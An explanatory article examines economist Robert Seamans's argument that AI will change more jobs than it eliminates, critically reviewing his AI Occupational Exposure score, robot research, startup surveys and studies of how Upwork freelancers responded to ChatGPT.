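# Robert Seamans on AI and jobs: why he expects exposed work to change more than disappear

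## What Seamans claims, and what an exposure score can show

Robert Seamans is a professor of management at New York University's Stern School of Business (NYU Stern), where he studies how firms use AI and robots and how this affects employment. In 2015 and 2016 he was a senior economist at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Since 2017 he has argued in columns, interviews and talks that AI will change far more jobs than it destroys.

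Seamans gets part of his research money from companies that sell AI. His February 2026 CV lists a $250,000 gift from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, made through the Tides Foundation in 2019, and two Microsoft grants from 2025 and 2026 totaling $162,500. The largest grant listed, $400,000 in 2024, came from the Smith Richardson Foundation. His optimism predates the company money. In *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2017) had already answered "no" to the question of whether AI will take all the jobs.

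Seamans's "no" still allows for some job losses. He told Singh (2025), in the interview *Robert Seamans On The Economic Effects Of AI*, that AI will probably make some jobs redundant and create others, while most existing jobs will stay but change a good deal. He disagrees with the pessimists about the balance between these effects. In a podcast excerpt in NYU Stern's *Professor Robert Seamans shares his outlook on AI's impact on the economy*, he expected "some substitution" but many more cases in which AI and workers complement each other, with employment growing as a result. He is less definite about what the new jobs will be. In The Wall Street Journal, he described four possible ones and added that there will be many that nobody can imagine today.

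Besides making these predictions, Seamans told Singh that AI can replace workers as well as help them, and that he would like people to direct their efforts towards helping. His best-known research, the AI Occupational Exposure score (AIOE), ranks occupations by how closely the abilities they use are related to AI. It does not forecast employment. Economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research still used it in 2026, in the institute's *What is really happening to jobs?*, to compare unemployment among more and less exposed workers.

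Four terms recur in the debate, and everyday usage often runs them together:

- Exposure is how closely the abilities an occupation uses match what AI can do. It does not tell us whether workers gain or lose.
- Augmentation means that AI helps a worker do more work or better work. Economists also say that AI complements the worker.
- Substitution means that AI does work that an employer used to pay a person to do.
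- Job loss is a fall in the number of people in employment. Substitution in some tasks may or may not cause it.

For example, a translation agency might use AI for first drafts and keep its translators for revision. AI would then substitute for translators in one task, but whether the agency ends up with fewer translators depends partly on how much more translation its customers order.

### How the score works

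Seamans built the score with Edward Felten of Princeton University and Manav Raj, who was then also at NYU Stern. They first measured past progress in AI. In the 2017 draft, Felten and colleagues used records from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, to work out how fast each of sixteen kinds of AI had advanced. They linked these kinds of AI to 52 human abilities, using a table drawn up with help from some computer science PhD students, and identified the occupations that relied most on the abilities where AI had advanced. They published the method in *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2018), where they applied it to the years 2010 to 2015.

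To check the draft, they looked at which occupation descriptions the US Bureau of Labor Statistics planned to update. Occupations with higher scores were more often due for an update, but the correlation was only 0.07, which is very weak support.

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) introduced the AIOE in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*. They stopped using the speeds of progress and looked ahead to the occupations that AI was likely to affect in some way. They chose ten applications of AI. Four deal with language: understanding written text, modelling language, translating it and turning speech into text. Three deal with pictures, and involve recognising the objects in them, answering questions about them and creating new ones. The other three are strategy games such as chess, real-time video games and recognising instrumental music. The list does not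 include conversation or writing computer programs. The foundation had categories for both, but at the time of the 2017 draft it had little or no data on their progress.

The 52 abilities come from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the abilities and tasks of more than 800 occupations. They include oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. To connect them to the ten applications, Felten and colleagues surveyed gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The answers gave a table of 520 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pairing of an application with an ability. Adding up the ten numbers for one ability gives that ability's exposure:

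A_j = x_1j + x_2j + … + x_10j

Here x_ij is the relatedness of application i to ability j. If the relatedness were 0.5 for all ten applications, A_j would be 5. Every application counts equally, and the sum doesn't include anything that two applications might achieve together.

Occupations use these abilities to very different degrees, so the next step is a weighted average. O\*NET rates each ability in each occupation for prevalence (L), on a scale that runs up to 7, and for importance (I), on a scale that runs up to 5. Felten and colleagues divide each rating by its maximum and multiply the results to get a weight. For chief executives, oral comprehension has a prevalence of 4.88 and an importance of 4.5, which makes a weight of about 0.63. Static strength has a prevalence of 0 and so drops out. The score for occupation k is:

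AIOE_k = Σ_j (A_j × L_jk × I_jk) ÷ Σ_j (L_jk × I_jk)

The sign Σ_j means "add up over all 52 abilities".

Suppose an occupation uses only two abilities, reading and lifting. Reading has an exposure of 6 and a weight of 0.75, and lifting has an exposure of 2 and a weight of 0.25. The numerator is 6 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25 = 5 and the denominator is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, so the score is 5.

Dividing by the bottom line keeps a job from looking more exposed simply because it draws on more abilities. If the same job also required balance, with an exposure of 2 and a weight of 1, the top line would rise to 7, but the bottom line would rise to 2 and the score would fall to 3.5. In the actual rankings, surgeons came third of all occupations on the undivided sum, one place ahead of physicists. After the division, physicists ranked 61st and surgeons 387th, because surgeons also rely on many physical abilities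 that have less to do with AI.

Finally, Felten and colleagues averaged the scores of the detailed occupations into scores for 774 broader ones, then rescaled them to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. If the mean before rescaling were 4 and the standard deviation 0.5, the invented job's score of 5 would become 2. Many published scores are negative, which means that exposure is below average, not that AI does harm.

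Rescaling turns the AIOE into a ranking. If AI improved and every A_j rose by half, the published scores would not change. A researcher can use them to show that accountants are more exposed than roofers, but not how exposed either group is in absolute terms or how far AI in general has advanced since 2021.

Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries are at the top of the ranking, and dancers and fitness trainers are at the bottom. Cognitive abilities account for most of the difference. Surgeons and slaughterers both need steady hands, but surgeons also need to reason deductively and notice problems, so they are at the 52nd percentile and slaughterers are at the 2nd. Sensory abilities, which include sight, hearing and speech, also matter. Accountants and mathematical technicians rely equally on cognitive abilities, but accountants are at the 99th percentile and the technicians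 are at the 68th because most of the accountants' other abilities are sensory.

The table of relatedness is an obvious weak point in the ranking because it records the opinions of gig workers and doesn't test what AI can do. Felten and colleagues found that respondents with graduate or computing degrees gave similar answers, and that leaving out some of the applications changed little. They also found a strong positive correlation between an occupation's score and the use of AI skills in its job advertisements. These checks make the ranking more credible, but they don't test whether people in the highly ranked occupations keep their jobs.

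### Exposure without a plus or minus

Every number in the formula is zero or more, so an ability raises the score whether AI could take it over from a worker or help the worker use it better. The total combines both cases, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

The exposure score deliberately does not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. In 2021 Felten and colleagues wrote that they were "agnostic about whether or when AI will augment or replace human labor". *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023), which adapted the score to language models, explains that it uses the word "exposure" for this reason. It gives the example of telemarketers, the most exposed occupation in the adapted version. Software could follow a call and suggest prompts to the human caller, or a bot could make the call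 alone, and the telemarketer's score would be the same.

Other researchers treat the score in the same way. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) reviewed such measures for the O\*NET programme in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*. They class the AIOE as a measure of general exposure, distinct from measures of automation and augmentation. They also describe how the consultancy PwC combined the AIOE with a separate International Monetary Fund index of how far AI complements people in each occupation, and used that second index to sort jobs into automated and augmented ones.

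In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research and concluded that it is still unclear whether exposure helps or harms workers. They point out that most exposure scores measure what is technically feasible and leave out the economic, legal and social factors that decide whether, and how fast, firms adopt the technology.

Data on pay and employment could show whether AI helps or hurts workers in exposed occupations, but the earliest attempt offered little support for Seamans's view. In the 2017 draft, Felten and colleagues compared their first scores with changes in employment and wages between 2010 and 2016. They found no significant correlation with employment and a weak negative correlation with wages (−0.17). They suggested that AI might be holding down pay in the affected occupations, but warned against reading too much into the result.

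The AIOE therefore doesn't justify either optimism or alarm about jobs, but Seamans offers other support for his optimism. He told Singh that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer, which spread through most of the economy and change how people organise work, have led to more jobs in the end. In *AI and Shocks to Labor Demand, Labor Supply and Labor Mobility*, his slides for the American Economic Association's 2026 meetings, Seamans (2026) added that people move from areas where demand for labour falls to areas where it rises. He wrote that technology shocks "should" increase employment, emphasising that word, and ended with a call for more research.

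### Why equal exposure can end differently

Part of the argument from history depends on prices. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain, a technology that raises productivity lowers prices, and employment can grow if consumers respond by buying much more. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Holiday flights have a higher elasticity than salt, because few people use more salt when it gets cheaper.

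The following numbers are the author's own illustration and don't come from a study. A trade employs 100 workers, who make 100 units of a product. AI then cuts the labour needed per unit by 20%. Labour is the only cost, wages stay the same and firms pass on the whole saving, so the price also falls by 20%. Exposure is the same in every row of the table, and only the customers differ.

| Price elasticity of demand | Units sold after the price cut | Workers needed |
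|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 112 | about 89 |
| 1 | 125 | 100 |
| 1.5 | about 140 | about 112 |

With a constant elasticity e, sales become 100 × 0.8^(−e). Each unit now needs 0.8 of a worker, so employment becomes 100 × 0.8^(1−e). AI substitutes for a fifth of the labour in each unit in all three rows, but employment falls only in the row where the elasticity is below 1.

Even in that row, the loss of 11 jobs may not be a loss to the whole economy. Customers now spend about 11% less on the product and can spend the difference on other things, which may create work in other trades. Seamans's point about people moving applies here, and it depends on whether the 11 workers have the skills for the new work and how long they go without pay while they look for it.

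The illustration also favours Seamans's argument in some respects. If firms keep part of the saving as profit, the price falls less and sales grow less. The illustration also assumes that each unit still needs 80% of the human labour it used to. If AI could make the product with no human labour, extra sales would add no jobs in that trade, however elastic the demand. The price argument supports Seamans only where the work still needs people, and his score does not measure how much of the work that is.

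## 2017 to 2022: robots, early AI and the case for optimism

In 2017 most of the public argument about automation concerned robots. In the Forbes column *We Won't Even Know If A Robot Takes Your Job*, Seamans (2017) complained that the US government did not collect information on businesses' use of robots, so researchers could not tell where robots replaced workers and where they helped them. Economists relied instead on shipment figures from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade association. These figures show how many robots went to each industry in each country, but not what happened at the firms that bought them.

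Seamans described two studies that used these figures. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found that robots may have produced about a tenth of economic growth in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They also found some evidence that average wages rose with robot use, but that low-skilled and middle-skilled people worked fewer hours. In an early version of their study of the US labour market, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that each additional robot reduced employment by seven jobs.

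Seamans's own example was Amazon, which had 15,000 warehouse robots in 2014 and 30,000 in 2015, while its workforce grew from 154,000 to 230,000. The robots carried shelves to employees, who picked out the goods to fill orders. He offered this as a single case in which robots seemed to complement labour. Amazon's workforce figures don't account for any jobs lost at shops whose customers switched to Amazon, and later research on robots has shown how much that omission can matter.

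He also opposed a tax on robots, which the European Union had considered and Bill Gates had proposed. In *No, Robots Should Not Be Taxed*, he argued that a tax would discourage investment, slow growth and reduce hiring wherever robots help workers. In *Tax Not the Robots* (2021), he added that "robot" is hard to define and that governments could help displaced workers in other ways, such as narrowing the gap between taxes on capital and on labour. However, the missing data weaken this argument too, because nobody can tell how much hiring a tax would prevent without knowing how often robots complement workers.

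Seamans's CV lists several Forbes columns from these years on robots, AI and economic policy:

- *No, Robots Should Not Be Taxed* (3 March 2017)
- *Universal Basic Income Is Not An Innovation Policy* (6 June 2017)
- *Artificial Intelligence is on the March. But is Government Ready?* (5 September 2018)
- *Trump's "American AI Initiative" Missed An Opportunity To Address Immigration And Data Collection* (12 February 2019)
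- *Will AI Stimulate The Cooling Economy? Not Any Time Soon* (30 October 2019)
- *The Complicated Relationship Between Robots and Workers* (13 January 2020), on some effects of robots and automation on workers and employment.

### From the complaint to a robot census

Seamans spent the next few years trying to fill the gap in the data. In a working paper, Seamans and Raj argued that researchers need figures from individual firms to learn when robots and AI replace labour and when they complement it. Seamans also worked with Catherine Buffington and Javier Miranda on questions for the US Census Bureau. The three interviewed plant managers to check that the managers understood the questions and could find the answers in their records.

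In its 2018 survey of about 50,000 manufacturing plants, the bureau asked about spending on robots, the number of new robots and the total in use. Plants with robots tended to be larger than those without. By preliminary estimates, more than 30% of workers in transport equipment, primary metals, and plastics and rubber worked next to robots.

In February 2021, in Brookings' *Robot census*, Seamans asked Congress to fund a short annual survey of workplaces in many industries, with yes-or-no questions about robots, machine learning and other technologies. The Census Bureau had run a similar survey of manufacturers in 1988, 1991 and 1993, then dropped it for lack of money. Seamans wanted answers from each workplace because a company's total can hide what happens at the site where robots are installed. Researchers could then link the answers to records of employment by occupation.

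Yes-or-no questions would keep the survey cheap, but they wouldn't distinguish a plant with one robot from a plant with a hundred. The survey could still have helped governments prepare for job losses as well as gains. In the 2017 column, Seamans had suggested using regional data on robots to test whether state unemployment insurance funds could cope with a rise in claims.

### The forecast of 2019

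In August 2019, without waiting for better data, Seamans predicted some substitution, far more complementarity and a net gain in jobs on the Working Capital Review podcast episode *Robert Seamans, NYU — AI and the Economy*. He already expected most occupations to survive in a changed form, as he later told Singh.

He illustrated this kind of change with his own profession. Thirty years earlier, professors wrote papers by hand and gave them to secretaries to type, but now they have to type their own. Seamans said the professor's occupation had survived and changed. The example also involves substitution, because secretaries lost that typing work.

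His main reason for optimism was the way firms adopt technology. When American factories switched from steam to electricity in the early 20th century, they took about five to seven years to become more productive because they had to rearrange production around the new machines. Seamans expected AI to require similar experiments. He hypothesized that firms that involved their workers in the experiments would gain the most.

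In another interview he told James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that he was a "techno-optimist". He said that substituting AI for human labour was "much harder than people realize" and that there was good reason to expect AI to complement workers in many ways. This argument is stronger for the near future than for the long run, because difficulty can delay substitution without preventing it.

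Seamans was less confident about timing. When the podcast host asked how soon productivity would rise, he answered "I don't know" and said that anyone who claimed to know was making it up. He then guessed that a modest increase would begin within three years and that AI would eventually add at least 10% to economic growth, a figure he took from research on robots.

Seamans worried more about inequality than about the total number of jobs. Workers might need online training to keep up with changes in their occupations, but in 2016 half of the households in the poorest fifth of the US population had no broadband. His academic writing was more guarded than his interviews. Furman and Seamans (2019) wrote in *AI and the Economy* that AI and robots may have mixed effects on labour, particularly in the short run, and that some occupations and industries could face upheaval.

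### What AI startups reported about their customers

By then Seamans had some evidence about AI in use. He and three co-authors had surveyed companies that were developing and selling AI products for *The Business of AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and colleagues, 2018). They wanted to test Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's well-known estimate that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation within a decade or so. They reasoned that if the estimate were true, jobs should already be disappearing at the first customers for AI.

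The survey ran online from May to September 2018. The team contacted 1,246 startups from the business database Crunchbase, and 103 replied, a response rate of 8.3%. Other lists and a newsletter brought the total to 179. Most had 50 employees or fewer, and about a third were still testing or developing their products.

The startups rated how their products benefited customers. About 55% strongly agreed that their products automated routine tasks or reduced labour costs, which the authors counted as replacing labour. But 98% strongly agreed with at least one benefit that the authors counted as enhancing human capabilities, such as making predictions or managing data.

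The difference between the 98% of startups that reported enhancement and the 55% that reported replacement is less impressive than it looks. Only two benefits counted as replacing labour, while almost all the others counted as enhancement, so a startup had more ways to report enhancement. One of those ways was creating new and improved products, which need not make any worker more capable. The two groups also overlap, since at least 53% of the startups must have reported both. NYU Stern's *Is the Human Workforce Doomed with the Rise of AI?* (2019) missed this overlap when it reported that 98% found AI enhanced human capabilities "instead of eliminating them".

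On jobs, 46% of the startups that answered said their products both created and eliminated jobs at customer firms. Another 26% said their products only created jobs, and 28% said they only eliminated them. Professional, managerial and marketing jobs tended to grow, while clerical, manual and frontline service jobs tended to shrink. One startup sold software that found contact details for sales prospects. The software removed the clerical work of searching for them, but it produced so many leads that the firms using it needed more salespeople.

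A survey of startups cannot establish what happened to their customers' staff, because a startup may never see a customer's payroll. The percentages are shares of startups, not jobs, so a product that created two sales jobs would count as much as one that eliminated 200 clerical jobs. Startups also have a commercial reason to play down job losses. Bessen and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by asking which occupations gained or lost jobs rather than whether the products put jobs at risk, but they warned that some answers might still be too favourable.

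To measure the effect on employment, researchers would need the customers' staff records from before and after they bought the software, and the same records from similar firms that did not buy it. The survey is also weak evidence against Frey and Osborne's estimate, which covered a much longer period than the few years these products had been on sale.

Bessen's historical research better supports the idea that most occupations change without disappearing. Of 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found that automation had eliminated only one, the elevator operator. But an occupation can survive with far fewer workers, so this count does not show how many jobs automation removes.

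### Pay in exposed occupations

In *The Occupational Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2019) used a forerunner of the AIOE to link past advances in AI to occupations, then compared the results with changes in wages and employment. On average, the occupations that AI affected most had a small rise in wages and no change in employment.

Occupations that required more software skills accounted for most of the link between AI's impact and higher wages. In higher-income occupations, AI's impact was associated with growth in both wages and employment. Felten and colleagues concluded that workers may need complementary skills and technologies to benefit from AI, and that it could widen the gap between the top and bottom of the labour market.

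This evidence fits Seamans's forecast better than the 2017 draft, which found a weakly negative correlation with wages. But the change of sign is a reason for caution, because the result seems to depend on how the researchers set up the comparison. Neither version found that exposed occupations as a whole had gained jobs, which is what Seamans predicted. High earners with software skills may also have done well in those years for reasons unrelated to AI.

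### Managers in car-parts plants

Seamans's hypothesis about involving workers came closest to being tested in the car industry. For *Complements or Substitutes?* (2019), Helper, Martins and Seamans made about three dozen site visits and collected surveys from 119 plants that supply carmakers. They distinguished two approaches to management. "Taylorist" managers, named after the engineer Frederick Taylor, separate planning from manual work and see technology as a substitute for labour. "Pragmatist" managers think that the people closest to production know things that nobody else does, and use technology to complement them.

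A related paper, *Who Profits from Industry 4.0?*, gives an example of such knowledge. A camera system at one carmaker sometimes rejected good parts. The team eventually found that the factory had large skylights, and the cameras could not see well on cloudy days when the sun was at a certain angle. People in the building could notice this, but an analyst elsewhere with only the camera data would have struggled to.

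The researchers scored each plant's pragmatism from 0 to 4, based on practices such as whether workers diagnosed faults and modified programs. Pragmatist plants were no more or less likely to have robots. Among plants with robots, each extra point was associated with an increase of about 9 percentage points in the chance that managers reported better quality. When the researchers controlled for plant size and local education, the estimate fell to about 7 points and became less certain.

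They found no clear link between pragmatism and lower labour costs. The estimate was a fall of 4 percentage points per point on the scale, with a margin of error from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 8. It came from only 60 plants. Managers' attitudes may influence what plants use robots for, but these results don't show that pragmatist managers keep more workers. Overall, 58% of the plants with robots reported that the robots had cut direct labour costs by at least 5%.

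### How robots can add jobs at one firm and cost jobs overall

Acemoglu and Restrepo lowered their estimate from seven jobs lost per robot to about 3.3 in the version published in 2020. Economists often express the result as a fall of 0.2 percentage points in the share of the population in work for each additional robot per thousand workers. The two figures agree. If 60% of people have jobs, a thousand workers correspond to a population of about 1,667, and 0.2% of that is about 3.3.

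Yet most studies of individual firms have found that firms add workers when they adopt robots. Both results can hold if adopters take business from their competitors. In an invented example, two firms each employ 100 people and make 100 units. One buys robots that cut the labour needed per unit by 20%, lowers its prices and increases its sales to 130 units, while the other's sales fall to 80. The adopter now needs 104 workers and its competitor needs 80, so total employment falls from 200 to 184.

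| | Units before | Units after | Workers before | Workers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with robots | 100 | 130 | 100 | 104 |
| Firm without robots | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| Both firms | 200 | 210 | 200 | 184 |

A researcher who studied only the first firm would find that robots created four jobs, even though they reduced employment across the industry by 16.

Seamans made this point himself in the Brookings report. He described research by Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo on French manufacturers, in which firms with robots added jobs but their competitors lost more. A study of Spain had found the same. He noted that nobody had the data to check whether this also happened in the US. His 2017 Amazon example is limited because growth at one company cannot show that total employment rose.

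More recent research has focused more on workers within firms. In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) followed Dutch firms and 333,000 workers between 2009 and 2020. Firms that adopted robots produced about 15% more and employed about 4% more people than similar firms that did not. Employment fell at competing firms.

Within the adopting firms, hourly pay fell by about 5.4% for workers whose tasks robots could do, such as routine manual work, and rose by about 3.4% for the others. Part of this difference arose because adopters already employed people with higher earning potential in jobs robots could not do. When the researchers compared the same workers over time, the effects shrank to a fall of about 1% and a rise of about 1.5%. Workers whose tasks robots could do were also less likely to stay employed.

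Economists still disagree about the total effect. Acemoglu and colleagues report that studies of whole industries typically find losses in jobs and pay. In Germany, however, growth outside manufacturing made up for the factory jobs that robots removed. A study in France found gains even for unskilled production workers, and one in Finland found no harm to low-skilled workers, though both covered other equipment as well as robots. Seamans expects AI to have an effect close to the German one, moving work between employers and industries while total employment holds up. In 2021 he still listed as open questions whether people who lose jobs at firms without robots find work at firms that have them, and whether AI has the same effects.

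## 2023 and 2024: his answer to the alarm over ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By late January the New York Post had run the headline "ChatGPT could make these jobs obsolete", which Felten and colleagues quoted in their March 2023 paper on language models and occupations. They thought most claims about the new tools, hopeful or fearful, were still speculation. They recalculated the exposure scores for language alone.

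### Recalculating the scores

The original AIOE gives all ten applications of AI the same weight, from translation to real-time video games. For the new version, Felten and colleagues put a weight, α, in front of each application's relatedness to an ability:

A_j = α_1 x_1j + α_2 x_2j + … + α_10 x_10j

They set the weight for language modelling to 1 and the other nine weights to 0, so an ability's exposure equalled its relatedness to language modelling. If inductive reasoning had a relatedness of 0.7 to language modelling, its exposure would be 0.7, however closely it was related to chess. The rest of the calculation stayed the same.

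Felten and colleagues reused survey answers that gig workers had given before ChatGPT existed, so the new scores contain no information about what ChatGPT in particular can do. The zero weights also removed reading comprehension and translation, although ChatGPT can do both.

The new scores have a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones, which means the old scores account for about 96% of the variation in the new ones. The 2021 ranking had already shown that desk work was far more exposed than manual work, and the revision added little information about that broad pattern.

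The top of the list changed much more, because many occupations there have similar scores and a small change in score can move an occupation many places. Only four of the original top 20 remained: history teachers, judges, arbitrators and clinical psychologists. University and college teachers took 14 of the 20 places, up from one, partly because O\*NET lists teachers of history, law and sociology as separate occupations, so one kind of work can take many places.

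A month later, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *Occupational Heterogeneity in Exposure to Generative AI*, added scores for image generation. Seamans (2024), in *Occupational Exposure to AI*, his slides for a talk to business economists, listed the occupations at the top of that ranking. The top five in each version are:

| Rank | Original AIOE | Language modelling | Image generation |
|---|---|---|---|
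| 1 | Genetic counsellors | Telemarketers | Interior designers |
| 2 | Financial examiners | English language and literature teachers* | Architects |
| 3 | Actuaries | Foreign language and literature teachers* | Chemical engineers |
| 4 | Purchasing agents | History teachers* | Art directors |
| 5 | Budget analysts | Law teachers* | Astronomers |

*At universities and colleges.

Air traffic controllers are 15th on the image list, although their job doesn't involve creating pictures. They probably rank so high because they rely on visual and spatial abilities, and the score links AI to abilities rather than tasks.

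Felten and colleagues also compared the language scores with 2021 wages in 708 occupations. They sorted the occupations by score into 20 groups of about 35 and plotted each group's average score against its average pay. The more exposed groups were clearly better paid. Averaging hides the differences within each group, so exposure and pay are less closely related across individual occupations than the plots suggest. The comparison also covers only one year, so it does not show whether AI raised or lowered anyone's pay.

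### "Most in danger"

Telemarketers came first in the language ranking. Their score would be the same whether AI gave a human caller live prompts or made the call alone. Even live prompts would not guarantee the caller's job. If the prompts let each caller make as many sales in half the time, the employer could run the same campaign with half the staff, or keep everyone and double the campaign.

Prakash (2023), in Fortune's *From telemarketers to English teachers, these jobs are most in danger*, began by writing that telemarketers and teachers "won't have much job security" and that the study had found the jobs most at risk. The study had ranked exposure but had not estimated danger. Further down, the article reported that employees might be replaced or have to adjust how they work, and that chatbots could help telemarketers by analysing customer feedback.

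In the same article, Seamans advised people in the listed occupations to "think proactively" about ways to use ChatGPT in their work, which he said would help them adjust and might make them more valuable to their employers. He also predicted that most employees would stay in their occupations while the nature of the work changed. Neither the advice nor the prediction comes from the scores. The advice also has limits. A telemarketer can learn to use ChatGPT, but the employer decides whether to buy software that prompts telemarketers or a bot that replaces them.

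However, the researchers had made it easy to read their results as alarming. Seamans had posted the top five on Twitter on 6 March, and readers who miss the definition of exposure can mistake such a ranking for a list of jobs that will disappear.

A June 2023 memo from MIT's Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, *Estimated Workforce Effects of Automation from AI*, also used the language scores to identify at-risk occupations and estimate how many jobs might be lost. Such an estimate requires an assumption about how much of the exposed work employers will hand over to AI, because the scores don't measure that.

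CBS News' *These 20 jobs are the most "exposed" to AI, ChatGPT, researchers say* was more careful, explaining that exposure could mean anything from job loss to AI helping with some tasks. It quoted Raj, who said the coming change was "still unclear" and might mean automation or more productive workers. In another interview with CBS News, Seamans said AI would change "the vast majority of the work we do" but affect each occupation differently. He expected some of the new jobs to go to people who can explain AI tools in simple terms.

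In March 2024 the Financial Times published Seamans's views on his own profession. In an excerpt in NYU Stern's *Professor Robert Seamans interview* (2024), he expects AI tools to help professors do their existing work better rather than take over their roles. He said they would "certainly" be faster, "and I hope it means that's better". His prediction about speed leaves open how many professors universities will need.

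In NYU Stern's *Thinking about Generative AI*, an interview for alumni, Seamans said it was too early for much systematic evidence on how jobs in general would change. He mentioned a study of call-centre employees in which AI tools made people more efficient, especially the less experienced. This is evidence of augmentation, but it does not show how many people the call centres will go on to employ.

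Because the effects were so uncertain, he wanted labour policies to be flexible and broad at first, rather than aimed at particular occupations. He also asked again for better official data, as he had in the robot debate. In the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2024) similarly asked governments to help find out when generative AI complements workers and when it replaces them.

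Seamans had often written about robots and jobs in his Forbes column, but his 2023 columns were, judging by their titles, about AI regulation and political advertising. His view on jobs after ChatGPT is spread across papers, talks and interviews.

In slides presented to the National Association for Business Economics on 29 September 2024, Seamans wrote that AI would create jobs, destroy jobs "and (mostly) change jobs", as the computer and the internet had done. He added that economists drawing lessons from earlier technologies should keep in mind today's conditions, including falling labour force participation and the growing concentration of business in fewer firms. Concentration weakens the price argument, because a firm with few competitors has less reason to pass on its savings.

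Seamans also told the economists they needed to understand how AI moves work from one person to another, and how people themselves move. "Humans are agentic", he said. He was already studying how freelancers had moved.

### How freelancers reacted to ChatGPT

Upwork is an online marketplace where clients post jobs and freelancers bid for them. Yiu, Seamans, Raj and Liu (2024), in *Strategic Responses to Technological Change*, examined how freelancers there changed their bidding after ChatGPT's launch. Murray (2025), in *How Are Freelancers Adapting to Gen AI?*, described Teng Liu as a research manager at Upwork.

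The project's slides from October 2024 carry Upwork's copyright notice. Through the company, the researchers got detailed private records that outsiders cannot easily check. Upwork also has a commercial interest in the subject, because its business depends on clients continuing to hire freelancers.

ChatGPT reached every field at once, so Yiu and colleagues had no untouched group of freelancers for comparison. In the slides, they used the previous year instead. They treated June 2021 to May 2022 as a placebo period and checked whether behaviour changed more after ChatGPT's launch than it had in the same season a year earlier.

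Suppose a freelancer's monthly bids fell from 20 to 10 after the launch, and from 20 to 18 at the same point in the placebo year. The estimated effect of ChatGPT would be a fall of 8 bids, because 2 of the 10 lost bids would probably have gone anyway. The method assumes that bids would have followed the same course in both years without ChatGPT. If technology companies had cut their spending on freelancers for some other reason in the second year, the method would wrongly attribute the resulting fall in bids to ChatGPT.

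Murray's article for Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's business journal, reports the main figures. The data contain about 6.6 million monthly records of job applications by 312,143 freelancers. Freelancers who had been active for at least three months before ChatGPT arrived submitted 51% to 62% fewer bids afterwards. The fall lasted nearly a year, while total earnings and contracts on the platform remained steady.

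A fall in bids does not necessarily mean a fall in work, since freelancers can bid less often and win more often. But steady totals do not show that existing freelancers kept their incomes. If 100 freelancers share $100,000 and another 25 join them, average earnings drop from $1,000 to $800 with no change in the total.

The incumbents' response depended on what had happened in their field:

- **Weaker demand.** Clients wanted less copywriting and translation. Freelancers in such fields were far more likely than others to move into entirely new categories of work.
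- **More competition.** Demand for software development and data analytics held up better, but many more freelancers bid for the jobs. Incumbents there put a smaller share of their bids into contracts worth over $1,000 and a larger share into cheaper ones.

Competition increased most among international freelancers, who may have used AI to get around language barriers or a lack of formal training. Raj thought that AI was "leveling the skill deficit". Later research on Upwork supports his view. In a study of nearly 50,000 freelancers from 2021 to early 2026, described in UCLA Anderson Review, Siddiq and Zhang found that freelancers with stronger profiles lost some of their advantage in getting hired.

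The October 2024 slides also report that more experienced and more highly skilled freelancers changed fields less than others did and were more likely to "embrace AI" within their existing fields. The researchers measured use of AI by looking for AI-related keywords in freelancers' public profiles, which show how freelancers advertised themselves but not whether AI improved their work.

### Cheaper contracts or more valuable ones?

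The May 2025 preprint reported a move towards lower-value jobs, as did Murray's article a month later. *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, the version by Yiu, Seamans and colleagues in the journal *Organization Science*, instead reports that freelancers more exposed to AI left their previous fields and shifted their bids towards higher-value contracts.

A change in the comparison may explain the difference. The 2024 slides compared one year with another, while the journal version compares freelancers who were more exposed before ChatGPT with those who were less exposed. Comparing freelancers over the same months helps to rule out a general slowdown, which would affect both groups. But the result is now relative, as this invented example shows:

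| Share of bids for high-value contracts | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed freelancers | 30% | 26% | −4 points |
| Less exposed freelancers | 30% | 20% | −10 points |

Both groups have moved to cheaper contracts. But the more exposed group has moved less, so it shows a shift of 6 points towards high-value contracts relative to the less exposed group. Another possibility is that the results describe different people. Murray linked the cheaper bids to fields with more competition, such as software, while the journal version groups freelancers by exposure.

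The journal abstract does not mention the earlier finding or explain the change. Until the authors do, it would be unwise to cite the study as evidence that AI pushed freelancers up or down the market.

The versions are more consistent about highly skilled freelancers. Murray reported that they were especially likely to turn towards cheaper jobs, and Yiu and colleagues found that they were less likely than others to move upmarket, change fields or cut back their bidding. The authors say this is because a freelancer who has spent years building one skill gives up more by starting again elsewhere.

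### Why adapting is not the same as augmentation

Raj told Knowledge at Wharton that the main story was that workers had shifted, not that jobs had "disappeared overnight." This fits Seamans's forecast only loosely. A translator who takes up other work because clients have stopped ordering translations has adapted to substitution, and AI has not helped her translate more or better.

To find augmentation, researchers would need to measure the output, quality or pay of people doing the same kind of work, and bids measure none of these. The 2024 abstract reported that changing position could soften the technology's negative effects on freelancers' performance, but this limits harm and isn't evidence of augmentation. In the journal version, Seamans and his co-authors argue that ChatGPT reduced the returns freelancers could expect from working in exposed fields.

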